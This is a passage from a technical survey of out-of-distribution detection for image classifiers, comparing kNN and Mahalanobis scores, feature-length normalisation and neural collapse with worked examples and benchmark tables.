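The proof that a threshold on $r_k$ matches an estimated Bayes classifier depends on how Sun and colleagues model unfamiliar data. A share $\varepsilon$ of test inputs is OOD, and their features have a constant density $c_0$ wherever the ID density $p_{\text{in}}$ is below some level $c_1$, and zero density elsewhere. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{ID}\mid z) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,p_{\text{in}}(z)}{(1-\varepsilon)\,p_{\text{in}}(z) + \varepsilon\,p_{\text{out}}(z)}.$$

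In the dense region $p_{\text{out}}$ is zero, so the probability is 1. In the sparse region it stays below a required level $\beta$ as long as

$$p_{\text{in}}(z) < \frac{\beta\,\varepsilon\,c_0}{(1-\beta)(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

The theorem sets $c_1$ equal to the right-hand side, so the classifier accepts exactly the inputs whose ID density is at least $c_1$. Substituting the kNN density estimate turns this minimum density into a maximum radius.

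Because the theorem assumes that $p_{\text{out}}$ is uniform, the best ranking depends only on the ID density. Any accurate density estimate would then work equally well, including a Gaussian one if the classes were Gaussian, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer kNN to MDS. For a real collection of unfamiliar images, the best ranking uses the ratio $p_{\text{in}}/p_{\text{out}}$. If fox features all fall at the edge of the "dog" cluster, that edge should be ranked as more suspicious than an empty region that no image reaches, but kNN does the opposite. The theorem also does not establish how close the estimated density is to the true one.

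### Narrow directions and curved classes

Stretching the feature space along one axis divides the density by the same factor everywhere, so it preserves a ranking by true density. But it changes the kNN ranking, because kNN averages the density over a ball that is equally wide in every direction. If familiar features spread by only 0.1 along an axis but lie about 1 apart overall, the ball extends far beyond the data along that axis. Moving its centre by 0.5 along the axis barely changes which features it contains, which is why kNN missed point A in the earlier example. More training data would shrink the ball, but halving its radius in 20 dimensions takes about a million times as many features.

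Suppose a Gaussian class has 768 feature dimensions, 100 with variance 1 and 668 with variance 0.01. The average squared distance from a familiar feature to the rest of its class is about 213, with a standard deviation of 14 between features. A deviation of 1 along a low-variance direction is ten standard deviations. It adds only 1 to the squared distance but 100 to MDS, enough to cross the 95% threshold. A deviation of 5 along a high-variance direction adds 25 to both, which is 1.8 standard deviations of the squared distance but only 0.6 of MDS. (kNN uses only the shortest distances, but the same imbalance affects them.)

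In *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy*, Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026) compared the two kinds of distance on the pretrained networks CLIP and DINOv2. They whitened the features with the overall covariance, so squared length became the class-free Mahalanobis distance. In one CLIP model, the top 95 of 768 directions accounted for 66% of the squared length before whitening and 12% after. The table gives the average AUROC over five OOD collections, with statistics fitted to 2,500 familiar images.

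| Network and familiar images | Class-free Mahalanobis | Same, leading directions only | kNN, cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, COCO scenes | 89.5% | 41.4% | 68.8% |
| CLIP, CIFAR-100 | 94.7% | 80.1% | 89.5% |
| DINOv2, COCO scenes | 97.4% | 16.7% | 95.7% |
| DINOv2, CIFAR-100 | 90.7% | 21.2% | 93.9% |

The low-variance directions alone scored within one point of the full Mahalanobis distance. This fits kNN's large deficit on CLIP with COCO, but not its good results on DINOv2. On DINOv2, the AUROC of 16.7% for the leading directions means that unfamiliar images usually lay closer to the centre of the familiar images than familiar ones did. Nearest-neighbour distance can still detect such images if no familiar images lie near the centre.

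Suppose a class has 100 training features evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. Their mean is the centre and their variance is 0.5 along each axis, so MDS gives the centre a score of 0 and every training feature a score of 2. The centre is therefore the most familiar point under MDS, even though no training feature lies there. With $k = 1$, kNN gives the centre a score of 1 and each training feature 0.06, so it correctly ranks the centre as less familiar. kNN has the same advantage whenever a class is bent or consists of several separate clusters.

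### How many neighbours?

The advantage disappears if $k$ is too large. With $k = 33$, the centre of the ring still scores 1, but the training features score 1.02, because the third of the ring nearest to each feature extends further from it than the ring's radius. For points spread evenly over an ordinary sphere, training features start to score higher than the centre when $k$ reaches about a quarter of the class.

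Sun and colleagues chose $k$ on validation data, and the chosen values are very different fractions of a class. The 50 neighbours used on CIFAR-10 are 1% of a class, and the 200 used on CIFAR-100 are 40%. ImageNet has about 1,280 training images per class, so 1,000 neighbours are most of a class, as are 10 neighbours in a 1% sample. When $k$ covers most of a class and the nearest class is well separated from the others, the score is roughly the distance to the far side of that class. kNN's results on ImageNet are therefore unlikely to come from following the detailed shape of each class, even though the features failed the test for normality.

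Ghosal, Sun and Li (2023), in *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, bound the combined damage from blurring, which grows with $k$, and noise, which shrinks with it. They consider the gap in average density between the dense and sparse regions, and show that the estimated gap is at least the true gap minus an error of order

$$\left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^{1/m} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

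With CIFAR-10's 50,000 images and $k = 50$, the first term is 0.03 for $m = 2$, 0.71 for $m = 20$ and 0.99 for $m = 512$. In high dimensions this term stays near 1 for any practical $k$ or $n$, so the bound guarantees little and cannot replace validation data. Lowering the dimension reduces the error, but it can discard information and shrink the true gap.

Ghosal and colleagues also cite a 1999 result by Beyer and others that the nearest and farthest of a set of random points become almost equally distant as the number of dimensions grows. If 50,000 points are spread evenly in a 2,048-dimensional cube, a smaller cube has to be 99.6% as wide to contain ten of them.

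Trained features are not spread evenly, however, and anisotropy weakens this effect. The squared distance between two features from the same Gaussian has mean $2\sum_i\lambda_i$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{8\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$. Their ratio is

$$\frac{\text{standard deviation}}{\text{mean}} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\text{participation ratio}}},$$

so the relative variation depends on the effective rank in the participation-ratio sense, not on the length of the feature vector. It is 3% for 2,048 equal variances but 20% for a participation ratio of 50. Whitening before kNN would make low-variance deviations count, but it would also equalise the variances and concentrate the distances. Concentrated distances can still separate inputs if unfamiliar features deviate in many directions at once.

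### The results of 2022

Sun and colleagues first tested kNN on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. The table gives the FPR95.

| OOD test set | kNN | Mahalanobis | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 27.97% | 9.24% | 54.41% |
| LSUN | 18.50% | 67.73% | 10.19% |
| iSUN | 24.68% | 6.02% | 27.52% |
| Textures | 26.74% | 23.21% | 55.23% |
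| Places365 | 47.84% | 83.50% | 42.77% |
| Average | 29.15% | 37.94% | 38.02% |

kNN had the best average without being the best on any test set. It came second on all five, whereas Mahalanobis distance and energy each did very well on some and badly on others. It is a reasonable choice when one doesn't know what kind of unfamiliar input to expect, but for a known kind another score may be much better.

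The average is even less informative when ImageNet is the familiar data. The next table adds two networks, a ResNet-50 trained with supervised contrastive learning and a ViT fine-tuned with cross-entropy.

| OOD test set | Energy, ResNet-50 | kNN, ResNet-50 | kNN, contrastive ResNet-50 | kNN, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 55.72% | 59.77% | 30.18% | 7.30% |
| SUN | 59.26% | 68.88% | 48.99% | 48.40% |
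| Places | 64.92% | 78.15% | 59.15% | 56.46% |
| Textures | 53.72% | 10.90% | 15.55% | 39.91% |
| Average | 58.41% | 54.68% | 38.47% | 38.02% |

On the ordinary ResNet-50, kNN beat energy only on Textures. Without that set, its average FPR95 was 68.9%, against 60.0% for energy. (The Mahalanobis baseline did far worse than both, and a later section discusses why.) On the ViT, iNaturalist was the easiest set for kNN, and Textures was much harder than on the ResNet. So kNN's strength on Textures comes from the ResNet's features, not from nearest-neighbour distance in general.

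Supervised contrastive learning pulls the normalised features of each class together and pushes different classes apart, so it optimises the kind of distance that kNN measures. On CIFAR-10, it lowered average FPR95 from 29.15% to 11.07% for kNN and from 37.94% to 16.52% for Mahalanobis distance, so changing the training mattered more than changing the detector. Sun and colleagues credit the compact classes for kNN's improvement. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss, because the contrastive CIFAR-10 network trained for 500 epochs and the ordinary one for 100, and the contrastive networks were also more accurate classifiers.

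Wang and Xiao (2026) report more recent figures for networks trained with standard recipes in *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, kNN had a higher AUROC than energy on far-OOD images (93.16% against 90.86%) but a lower one on near-OOD images (81.57% against 82.50%). The pattern was the same on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, kNN did better than energy on both.

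### Correcting for local density

One remedy for unequal densities is to compare the distance to a stored feature with that feature's own distance to its neighbours. In the example of the disc and the ball, the hovering feature would then stand out, because its distance is five times what is normal for the disc. In *Mind the Gap*, Wilkinghoff, Wichern and colleagues (2026) studied this correction for detecting faulty machines by their sound. Most of their datasets have 990 training recordings of each machine under its usual conditions and only 10 under changed conditions, so a single distance threshold treats the two groups unequally. The correction raised the average performance score, which is based on AUROC, from 62.90% to 65.90%.

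It worked best with only one or two neighbours. With more, the neighbourhoods of the rare recordings extended into other clusters, and most of the benefit gradually disappeared. Wilkinghoff and colleagues therefore end each neighbourhood where the distance jumps suddenly. The choice of how many neighbours to use then mattered much less, but the score was only 0.19 points higher than with the best fixed setting.

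On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the local outlier factor, an older score that corrects for local density, did much worse than plain kNN. Sun and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 40.06% for the local outlier factor and 11.07% for kNN on the same contrastive features. CIFAR-10's classes are all the same size, so there may be little imbalance to correct, and the correction makes the score more lenient around isolated training features.

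Wang and Xiao's experiments show that a badly chosen local scale can work worse than a common one. They scored each input by its similarity to a few stored features per class, using a kernel whose width determines how fast similarity falls with distance. On ImageNet validation data, the AUROC was 73.16% with widths fitted separately for each class and 87.06% with a common width. They had fitted the widths to classify familiar images, using only 12 images per class, so the widths may not reflect local density. Replacing the five stored features of each class with their average direction raised the AUROC further, to 90.24%. With so few examples, an average probably represents a class more reliably than the individual examples do.

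### Changing the features

Other variants alter the features before measuring distance. In *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that extreme training features lie close to near-OOD images and make them look familiar. They cap each coordinate of the stored features at a chosen percentile of its deviation from the mean. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, this lowered kNN's FPR95 on iNaturalist by 5.65 points without harming detection of Textures. A large $k$ already limits the influence of a few outlying images, so the benefit probably has another source. A cap at the 95th percentile would also alter typical stored features, changing about 100 of their 2,048 coordinates.

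Sun and colleagues instead capped unusually high activations, which are common in unfamiliar images. This lowered the average FPR95 of their contrastive ImageNet network from 38.47% to 26.45%.

To reduce the number of dimensions, Ghosal and colleagues retrain the network so that each class's logit uses only the coordinates that contribute most to it. This lowered kNN's average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 from 47.21% to 31.25% and slightly raised classification accuracy. But they still measure distance over the whole feature vector at test time, so the experiment shows that this training produces better features for kNN, not that measuring distance in fewer dimensions is better.

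*Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) applies kNN to the logits. It measures the distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour in each class, takes the smallest of these distances and subtracts the average distance to the other classes. An input midway between two classes therefore scores as less familiar than one equally far from its nearest class but far from all the others. Because the score uses only logits, it cannot detect deviations in the null space of the head.

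Wang and Xiao also tested whether moving a feature in steps towards the stored training features before scoring it improves detection. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the 200-class ImageNet subset, the best number of steps raised the AUROC by 0.1 to 0.8 points. On full ImageNet, every number of steps they tried lowered the AUROC, by at least 1.63 points for near-OOD images and 3.07 for far-OOD images.

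This is because the movement can also make unfamiliar inputs look more familiar. Ignoring ties, the change in AUROC equals the share of ID–OOD pairs that the movement switches from the wrong order to the right one, minus the share it switches the other way. In a second experiment, Wang and Xiao moved each feature only towards the class it already resembled most. This raised the AUROC from 71.79% to 72.93% on held-out ImageNet data, but lowered it on the other three datasets in all nine runs. In one CIFAR-10 run, it corrected the order of 0.57% of the pairs and put 2.17% in the wrong order.

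## What does the length of a feature vector do to distance scores?

Every feature has a direction and a length, and the distance between two features depends on both. If the features have lengths $a$ and $b$ and meet at an angle $\theta$, their squared distance is

$$(a-b)^2 + 2ab\,(1-\cos\theta).$$

At the same angle, long features are therefore farther apart than short ones. Two features of length 20 at an angle of 30 degrees are 10.4 apart. Two features of length 10 at 50 degrees are 8.5 apart, even though their directions differ more.

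Sun and colleagues encountered this problem with kNN. On their contrastive ResNet-50, familiar images had longer features than unfamiliar ones, so familiar features could lie far from their neighbours. Normalising the features lowered the average FPR95 by 61.05 points to 38.47%, which implies about 99.5% without normalisation, worse than the 95% expected from random scores. However, the experiment covers only one network, trained with a contrastive loss that compares normalised vectors and so leaves feature lengths largely unconstrained. Networks trained with cross-entropy may need normalisation less.

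### One covariance for long and short classes

Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance, so it adjusts for the overall scale of the features. If every feature vector became twice as long, no score would change. But it cannot adjust for differences in length between classes, because all classes share one covariance matrix.

Suppose two equally common classes have the same spread of directions, but the features of one are three times as long. Deviations from the class mean are then three times as large in the long class, so the variances might be 1 and 9 in each of 768 directions. The shared covariance averages these to 5. The average MDS is 154 for members of the short class and 1,382 for members of the long class. To accept 95% of all familiar images, the threshold has to be about 1,470. An unfamiliar image near the short class can deviate from that class's mean about three times as far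 as a typical member and still be accepted.

Müller and Hein argue that differences in length explain why MDS fails on many networks. They start from what the Gaussian model predicts. If a class has mean $\mu$ and covariance eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, the squared length of its features has mean $\sum_i \lambda_i + \lVert\mu\rVert^2$ and variance

$$\sum_i \left(2\lambda_i^2 + 4\mu_i^2\lambda_i\right),$$

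where $\mu_i$ is the component of the mean along eigenvector $i$. Take 1,024 dimensions, a variance of 1 in each and $\lVert\mu\rVert^2 = 1024$. The squared length is then 2,048 on average with a standard deviation of 78, so the lengths vary by only about 2% around 45.

Müller and Hein sampled random features from a Gaussian model with the means and covariance fitted to SwinV2-B, a transformer with 1,024 feature dimensions. The lengths of the simulated features varied little. The real lengths varied much more, both between and within classes, and had heavy tails, meaning that extreme values were far more common than in a Gaussian. Deviations from the class mean along single directions also had heavy tails, both on SwinV2 and on another transformer, DeiT3. The exception was a ViT trained with augreg, a tuned combination of data augmentation and regularisation, whose feature lengths behaved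 roughly as the Gaussian model predicts.

To measure how much the classes differ in spread, Müller and Hein whiten the features and compare each class's covariance $\Sigma_c$ with the shared one:

$$\mathbb{E}_u\big[(u^{\top}A_c\,u)^2\big], \qquad A_c = \Sigma_W^{-1/2}(\Sigma_c - \Sigma_W)\,\Sigma_W^{-1/2},$$

where $u$ is a random unit vector. Averaged over the classes, this deviation is 0 if all classes have the same covariance, and 0.64 in the example with variances of 1 and 9. A value of 0.25 means that the variance of a class typically differs from the shared variance by half. Sampling error contributes little. With about 1,280 images per class, it would produce a deviation of only about 0.002 if the classes were Gaussian.

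The table compares this deviation with the FPR95 of MDS, averaged over the five OOD test sets from the earlier comparison of 22 networks. The last two networks were trained only on ImageNet-1K, while the others were pretrained on larger datasets.

| Network | Deviation, raw | Deviation, normalised | FPR95, raw | FPR95, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, augreg | 0.05 | 0.05 | 25.7% | 28.3% |
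| ViT-B, augreg2 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 54.2% | 38.2% |
| ViT-B, miil | 0.12 | 0.09 | 47.1% | 30.4% |
| ViT-B, CLIP | 0.17 | 0.08 | 43.2% | 28.1% |
| SwinV2-B | 0.26 | 0.12 | 41.6% | 26.7% |
| DeiT3-B | 0.24 | 0.15 | 39.8% | 32.5% |
| EVA02-B | 0.21 | 0.14 | 25.5% | 21.0% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.17 | 0.11 | 33.6% | 24.3% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 25.0% | 21.0% |
| ConvNeXt-B, ImageNet-1K | 0.22 | 0.12 | 54.2% | 44.6% |
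| ConvNeXtV2-B, ImageNet-1K | 0.22 | 0.14 | 46.3% | 37.5% |

Normalisation made the class variances more alike on every network except the augreg ViT, where they were already similar. But the deviation predicts detection performance poorly. ConvNeXtV2-B had one of the highest deviations both before and after normalisation, yet it also had the lowest FPR95 both times, though EVA02-B tied with it after normalisation. Among the networks that improved, the miil ViT had the smallest fall in deviation but the largest fall in FPR95, 16.7 points. Unequal class variances are therefore at most part of the explanation.

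### Why short features pass as familiar

Among individual images on SwinV2-B, longer features had higher MDS scores, whether or not the images were in-distribution. Müller and Hein found the same correlation on a ConvNeXt and a CLIP network, but not on the augreg ViT.

They then multiplied the features of unfamiliar images by $t$ and left the familiar features unchanged. Doubling the length of the unfamiliar features reduced the FPR95 on SwinV2-B to zero. At about half the original length, the detector accepted every unfamiliar image as familiar, and it still did at $t = 0$, where all the unfamiliar features become the zero vector.

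The formula for MDS explains this surprising result. Write an unfamiliar feature as $\mu_c + \delta$. After the multiplication, its deviation from the class mean is $t\delta - (1-t)\mu_c$. If the two terms are perpendicular after whitening, the distance to that mean is

$$t^2 D + (1-t)^2 M,$$

where $D$ is the original distance and $M$ is the distance from the class mean to the zero vector. Suppose the threshold is 1,100, $D$ is 1,300 and $M$ is 400. The original feature is flagged as OOD. At half the length it scores only 425 and passes, while at twice the length it scores 5,600.

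Shortening a feature shrinks its deviations in all 1,024 directions at once, and only the move towards the origin increases its Mahalanobis distance. That increase is small if lengths vary a lot within classes, because the covariance then includes a large variance along the direction of the class mean.

Images of a single colour or of plain noise often produce small activations and hence short features. This would explain why MDS struggles to detect such images, a weakness reported by Bitterwolf and colleagues. They proposed 17 sets of synthetic images as "unit tests" that any detector should pass. Müller and Hein count a test as failed if the FPR95 is at least 10%. Plain MDS failed 5 of the 17 tests on ConvNeXtV2, 10 on SwinV2 and 14 on a CLIP network. After normalisation, it passed all 17 on all three networks.

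In the full results, 35 of 39 networks failed at least one test before normalisation, and 20 still did afterwards. The average number of failures fell from 9.1 to 3.3. Two networks trained only on ImageNet-1K, ConvNeXt-B and DeiT3-B, still failed 15 tests each, so short features cannot be the only reason for these failures.

### Mahalanobis++

Müller and Hein call MDS on normalised features Mahalanobis++. The method normalises the training features before estimating the class means and covariance, and each test feature before scoring it. It has no settings to tune. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) uses the same procedure and adds $10^{-5}$ to every variance so that the covariance matrix can be inverted. This constant can matter after normalisation, because the variances of unit-length vectors add up to at most 1 and so average less than 0.0005 over 2,048 dimensions.

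Müller and Hein tested 44 networks with ImageNet as the familiar data. Normalisation lowered the average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9% and improved 41 of the networks. On NINCO, SwinV2-B went from 58.2% to 31.3%, the same as the augreg ViT-B without normalisation. The largest improvement by far was on a contrastive ResNet-50, from 95.5% to 44.5%, which fits Sun and colleagues' result for kNN on the same kind of network. Without the ResNet-50, the average improvement would be 6.6 points instead of 7.6.

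On CIFAR-100, the average over eight networks fell from 52.5% to 44.1%. RMD benefited less, falling from 41.8% to 38.9% on the 44 ImageNet networks. One likely reason is that RMD subtracts a distance that ignores class and also grows with length, which already cancels part of the effect of length.

Discarding length explains only part of why Mahalanobis++ works well. The cosine of the angle between a feature and the nearest class mean also ignores length, but it weights all directions equally. On NINCO, this simpler score had an FPR95 of 45.9% with SwinV2-B, midway between plain MDS and Mahalanobis++. Mahalanobis++ beat it on 42 of the 44 networks.

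Normalisation also spread the false alarms over more classes. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, SwinV2-B rejected images from 634 classes before normalisation and 728 after. ImageNet's test set has 50 images per class, so random rejections would affect about 920 classes. Some classes still produced more than their share of false alarms.

### Three networks that got worse

Normalisation raised the FPR95 on two augreg ViTs pretrained on ImageNet-21K, from 25.7% to 28.3% on the base-size network and from 21.0% to 23.9% on the large one. Their feature vectors already varied little in length, so normalisation had little variation to remove.

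Small changes in training can remove this advantage. The augreg2 network in the table was fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K from an augreg checkpoint, but with a different learning rate and different augmentations. Its accuracy is slightly higher than that of the augreg ViT-B (85.1% against 84.5%), but the lengths of its feature vectors vary strongly and its FPR95 with plain MDS is 54.2%.

*How to Train Your ViT for OOD Detection* (Müller and Hein, 2024), a study of many ViTs, had already found that MDS is sensitive to fine-tuning. It compared two learning rates for fine-tuning networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K. On the synthetic unit tests, the lower rate gave an FPR95 of around 0% for most checkpoints, while the higher rate never gave less than 30%. Some of the networks that failed were among the most accurate. A higher learning rate may harm MDS by making the lengths of the feature vectors more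 variable, but other changes to the features could have the same effect.

For the third exception, a ResNet-50, normalisation raised the average FPR95 from 49.5% to 52.0%. It lowered the FPR95 from 75.5% to 65.4% on the near-OOD sets (NINCO and SSB-Hard) but raised it from 32.2% to 43.0% on the three far-OOD sets. The larger ResNet-101 showed the same pattern, although its overall average improved. On these networks, length seems to help MDS detect far-OOD images.

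### Keeping some of the length

Normalisation need not be all or nothing. Janiak and colleagues divide each feature by a power of its length:

$$\phi_\beta(z) = \frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert^{\beta}}.$$

The direction stays the same and the new length is $\lVert z\rVert^{1-\beta}$. With $\beta = 0$ the feature does not change, and with $\beta = 1$ it has length one, as in Mahalanobis++. Values in between reduce the differences in length. For features of length 4 and 16, $\beta = 0.5$ gives lengths of 2 and 4, so the ratio drops from four to two. A negative $\beta$ increases the differences, and a $\beta$ above 1 reverses the order, so the longer feature becomes the shorter one. With $\beta = 2$, the lengths 4 and 16 become 0.25 and 0.0625.

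Janiak and colleagues tried values from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.25. The best one varied widely between networks and between OOD test sets, so they looked for a way to choose $\beta$ from familiar data alone:

1. For each $\beta$, rescale the features and compute the product of LID and spectral slope, the same product that they use to predict MDS errors across networks.
2. Average the products at the two ends of the range to get a reference level.
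3. Choose the $\beta$ between the ends whose product is farthest from that level, whether above or below it. If the curve is almost flat, choose the $\beta$ with the highest product.

For instance, if the product is 0.06 at $\beta = -2$ and 0.08 at $\beta = 2$, the reference level is 0.07. A peak of 0.15 at $\beta = 0.75$ would then be chosen over a dip to 0.05 elsewhere. Janiak and colleagues ignore the ends of the range because an extreme value there may only reflect where the search stopped.

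The next table shows the FPR95 of MDS for five of the twelve networks in their main comparison, and the average over all twelve.

| Network | Unscaled, $\beta = 0$ | Normalised, $\beta = 1$ | Chosen $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, augreg | 35.7% | 38.7% | 35.8% |
| ViT-L, augreg | 25.3% | 28.2% | 25.3% |
| ViT-B, CLIP | 33.5% | 27.8% | 26.4% |
| DeiT3-L | 36.6% | 34.2% | 33.4% |
| EVA02-B | 40.8% | 38.2% | 39.5% |
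| Average of twelve | 37.2% | 36.0% | 35.3% |

Choosing $\beta$ improves on full normalisation by only 0.7 points on average, and most of that comes from the two augreg ViTs. Müller and Hein found normalisation harmful on these networks, and the rule does well there because it roughly matches the unscaled features. On the other ten networks, the average improvement is about 0.2 points. So far, the rule is mainly useful for identifying networks whose features are better left unnormalised.

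The rule beat both fixed settings on seven of the twelve networks. It did worse than full normalisation on three, including EVA02-B. Across a longer list of 21 networks, the average FPR95 was 40.4% unscaled, 37.6% normalised and 37.2% with the chosen $\beta$. On a large EVA02 network in that list, the chosen $\beta$ gave an FPR95 of 40.2%, worse than 37.0% unscaled and 37.8% normalised.

The benefit of normalisation was also much smaller than in Müller and Hein's study, at 1.2 points on the twelve networks. The choice of networks doesn't fully explain the difference. For the same CLIP network, Müller and Hein measured a fall from 43.2% to 28.1%, and Janiak and colleagues measured one from 33.5% to 27.8%. The figures with normalisation are close, so the two studies differ mainly in how badly plain MDS performed.

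### What normalisation discards

After normalisation, all features along the same ray from the origin get the same score. The three-dimensional example shows the drawback. Point A, (4, 0, 0.5), has an unusual third coordinate. Points B, (1, 0, 0), and G, (40, 0, 0.1), lie in almost the same direction as class 1, but B is much shorter and G is much longer. Bold again marks scores above the training range, and kNN uses $k = 1$.

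| Score | Training features | A | B | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kNN, raw | 1.43 | 1.08 | **2.00** | **35.00** |
| kNN, normalised | 0.01 to 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| MDS, raw | 3 | **25** | **18** | **2,593** |
| MDS, normalised | 1.6 to 4.0 | **22.8** | 1.1 | 1.1 |

After normalisation, B lies 0.02 from the nearest training feature and A lies 0.09 away. Some training features are 0.25 from their nearest neighbour, so kNN flags neither point. kNN had already missed A before normalisation, but B and G are new errors. MDS still detects A, whose direction is unusual given how little the third coordinate varies, but now misses B and G as well.

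*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) describes normalisation as removing the Mahalanobis score's dependence on feature length. This is true when the feature's direction is fixed, but the score can still correlate with the original length if long features tend to point in particular directions.

*Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) fits a normalising flow, a neural network that learns a probability density, to the features. (The name has nothing to do with feature normalisation.) The learned density still correlated with the features' original length and with classification accuracy when the flow was trained on normalised features, but not when it was trained on unnormalised ones. Normalisation also greatly improved the detection of far-OOD images. The paper's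 explanation is that, without it, a perfect picture of a cat can receive a low density merely because its feature vector is unusually long.

### Length as a warning sign

Other researchers use length itself to detect unfamiliar images. Familiar features are likely to be longer because cross-entropy training pushes their length up. A logit is the product of the feature's length, the weight vector's length and the cosine of the angle between them, plus a constant. Once the correct class has the largest logit, lengthening the feature increases the classifier's confidence and reduces the training loss. With the constants at zero, doubling the length of a feature with logits of 4 and 1 changes them to 8 and 2, which raises the probability of the first class from 95% to 99.8%. The energy score already benefits from this difference in length, because longer features with the same direction usually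 have larger top logits and lower energy.

*Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) measures length inside the network instead of at the final feature. It creates pseudo-OOD images by altering familiar ones and selects the block of layers where the average length for familiar images is largest relative to that for altered ones. At test time, an unusually short output from that block marks an image as unfamiliar. The paper acknowledges that unrecognisable or adversarial images can also activate a network strongly, and the score would miss such images.

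*Out-of-distribution detection based on subspace projection of high-dimensional features* (2024) also treats a short feature vector as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. However, it describes any single feature measure as unsuitable for datasets with very many classes, and combines length with other measures.

The main difficulty is that unfamiliar images sometimes have longer features than familiar ones. Müller and Hein found that on ordinary pretrained networks, natural OOD images, such as those in NINCO, often had longer features than ImageNet images, while noise images tended to have shorter ones. A detector that flags short features would catch the noise but tend to accept the natural images. Müller and Hein point out that earlier evidence for short OOD features came mostly from simple networks trained for a very long time. Sun and colleagues' contrastive ResNet-50 also had longer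 features for familiar images, so whether unfamiliar images have longer or shorter features depends on both the network and the kind of image.

Training can make the difference in length more dependable. *T2FNorm* (2023) normalises features to a fixed length before they reach the head during training, but keeps their original lengths when scoring. The aim is for unfamiliar images to produce much shorter features at test time, and therefore smaller logits. The paper advises against normalising at test time because lengthening the weak features of unfamiliar images makes them resemble familiar ones. This is consistent with Müller and Hein's advice, which concerns networks that weren't trained to make length informative.

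A detector can also use direction and length in separate terms. NNGuide, one of the methods in Müller and Hein's comparison, multiplies the energy score by a kNN score computed on normalised features, so length still affects the result through the logits. Its average FPR95 on the 44 networks was lower than that of either score alone.

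## What happens to the scores when features collapse to a few directions?

Neural collapse, the late-training state mentioned earlier, is the extreme case of a network that uses few of its feature dimensions. *MahaVar* lists four properties that the features and the head approach together:

1. The features of each class shrink to a single point, the class mean.
2. The class means, measured from the overall mean, become equally long and equally far apart.
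3. The head's weight vector for each class points in the same direction as that class's mean.
4. The classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest mean.

With $C$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two means is $-1/(C-1)$, which gives 120 degrees for three classes, 96.4 degrees for ten, and 90.06 degrees for 1,000. The means span $C-1$ dimensions, so a fully collapsed ResNet-50 with six classes would place all its training features at six points in a five-dimensional subspace of its 2,048-dimensional feature space.

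Full collapse usually requires training long after the network classifies every training image correctly. But Liu and Qin (2023) point out in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse* that features start to collapse early in training, so ordinary networks show partial collapse.

### Why training removes directions

For a fixed head, the cross-entropy loss of an image is a convex function of its feature. Moving every feature in a class to the class mean therefore never increases the training loss, and it reduces the loss if the features' logits differed by more than a constant added to every logit. Cross-entropy thus does not reward a network for preserving differences between images of the same class.

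Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2023), in *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization*, cite a stronger result, that if feature lengths have an upper limit, the loss reaches its minimum only when the classes have fully collapsed. Both arguments assume that training can place each feature anywhere. But a real network computes features from pixels, and it may be unable to give very different images of one class the same features.

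These arguments concern familiar images. Yang and colleagues use a linear model to show how a network can also stop responding to unfamiliar ones. An input is $x = y\,a + s$, where the label $y$ is 1 or −1, $a$ is the direction that separates the classes, and $s$ is variation unrelated to the label. The feature is $z = Ax$, and training minimises the classification loss plus a penalty on large weights. A part of $A$ that responds to directions perpendicular to $a$ increases the penalty without improving the predictions, so the best $A$ responds only to $a$. An unfamiliar input that differs from a familiar one by a vector $\delta$ perpendicular to $a$ then has exactly the same feature, because $A\delta = 0$. (The argument also requires the variation along $a$ to be uncorrelated with the variation in other directions. Otherwise the network could use those directions to cancel noise.)

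A network can learn to tell tissue types apart, for instance, without representing that the images come from a microscope, because all its training images do. Yang and colleagues call the resulting loss of information domain-sensitivity collapse. They expect it to be worst when all the training images are of one kind.

### Do unfamiliar features collapse too?

A low effective rank means only that *familiar* features vary in few directions. Its effect on detection depends on where the network puts unfamiliar features. In the three-dimensional example, point A, (4, 0, 0.5), is unusual only in its third coordinate, which is 0.1 or −0.1 for the training features. The table shows what happens to A's scores if the network shrinks that coordinate. Bold marks scores above the training range.

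| Third coordinate: training features, A | MDS | ViM | kNN | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.1, 0.5 (original) | **25** | **16** | 1.08 | −4.00 |
| ±0.001, 0.5 | **250,000** | **1,996** | 1.12 | −4.00 |
| ±0.001, 0.005 | **25** | **16** | 1.00 | −4.00 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | −4.00 | 1.00 | −4.00 |

In the second row, the training features have almost collapsed onto a plane but A still lies outside it. MDS and ViM both gain enormously. In the last row, the network maps everything into the plane and A lands exactly on the mean of class 1. Every score then fails, as with point C. (MDS uses the pseudo-inverse here, and ViM has no residual left to rescale, so it equals the energy.)

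In the third row, an intermediate case, the coordinate shrinks by a factor of 100 for both the training features and A. MDS and ViM do not change, because MDS divides by the training variance and ViM's $\alpha$ grows as the training residuals shrink. A weaker signal therefore need not harm these two scores, as long as the variation in the training features shrinks by the same factor. Euclidean distance has no such correction, so kNN on a real network can lose a signal that MDS still detects.

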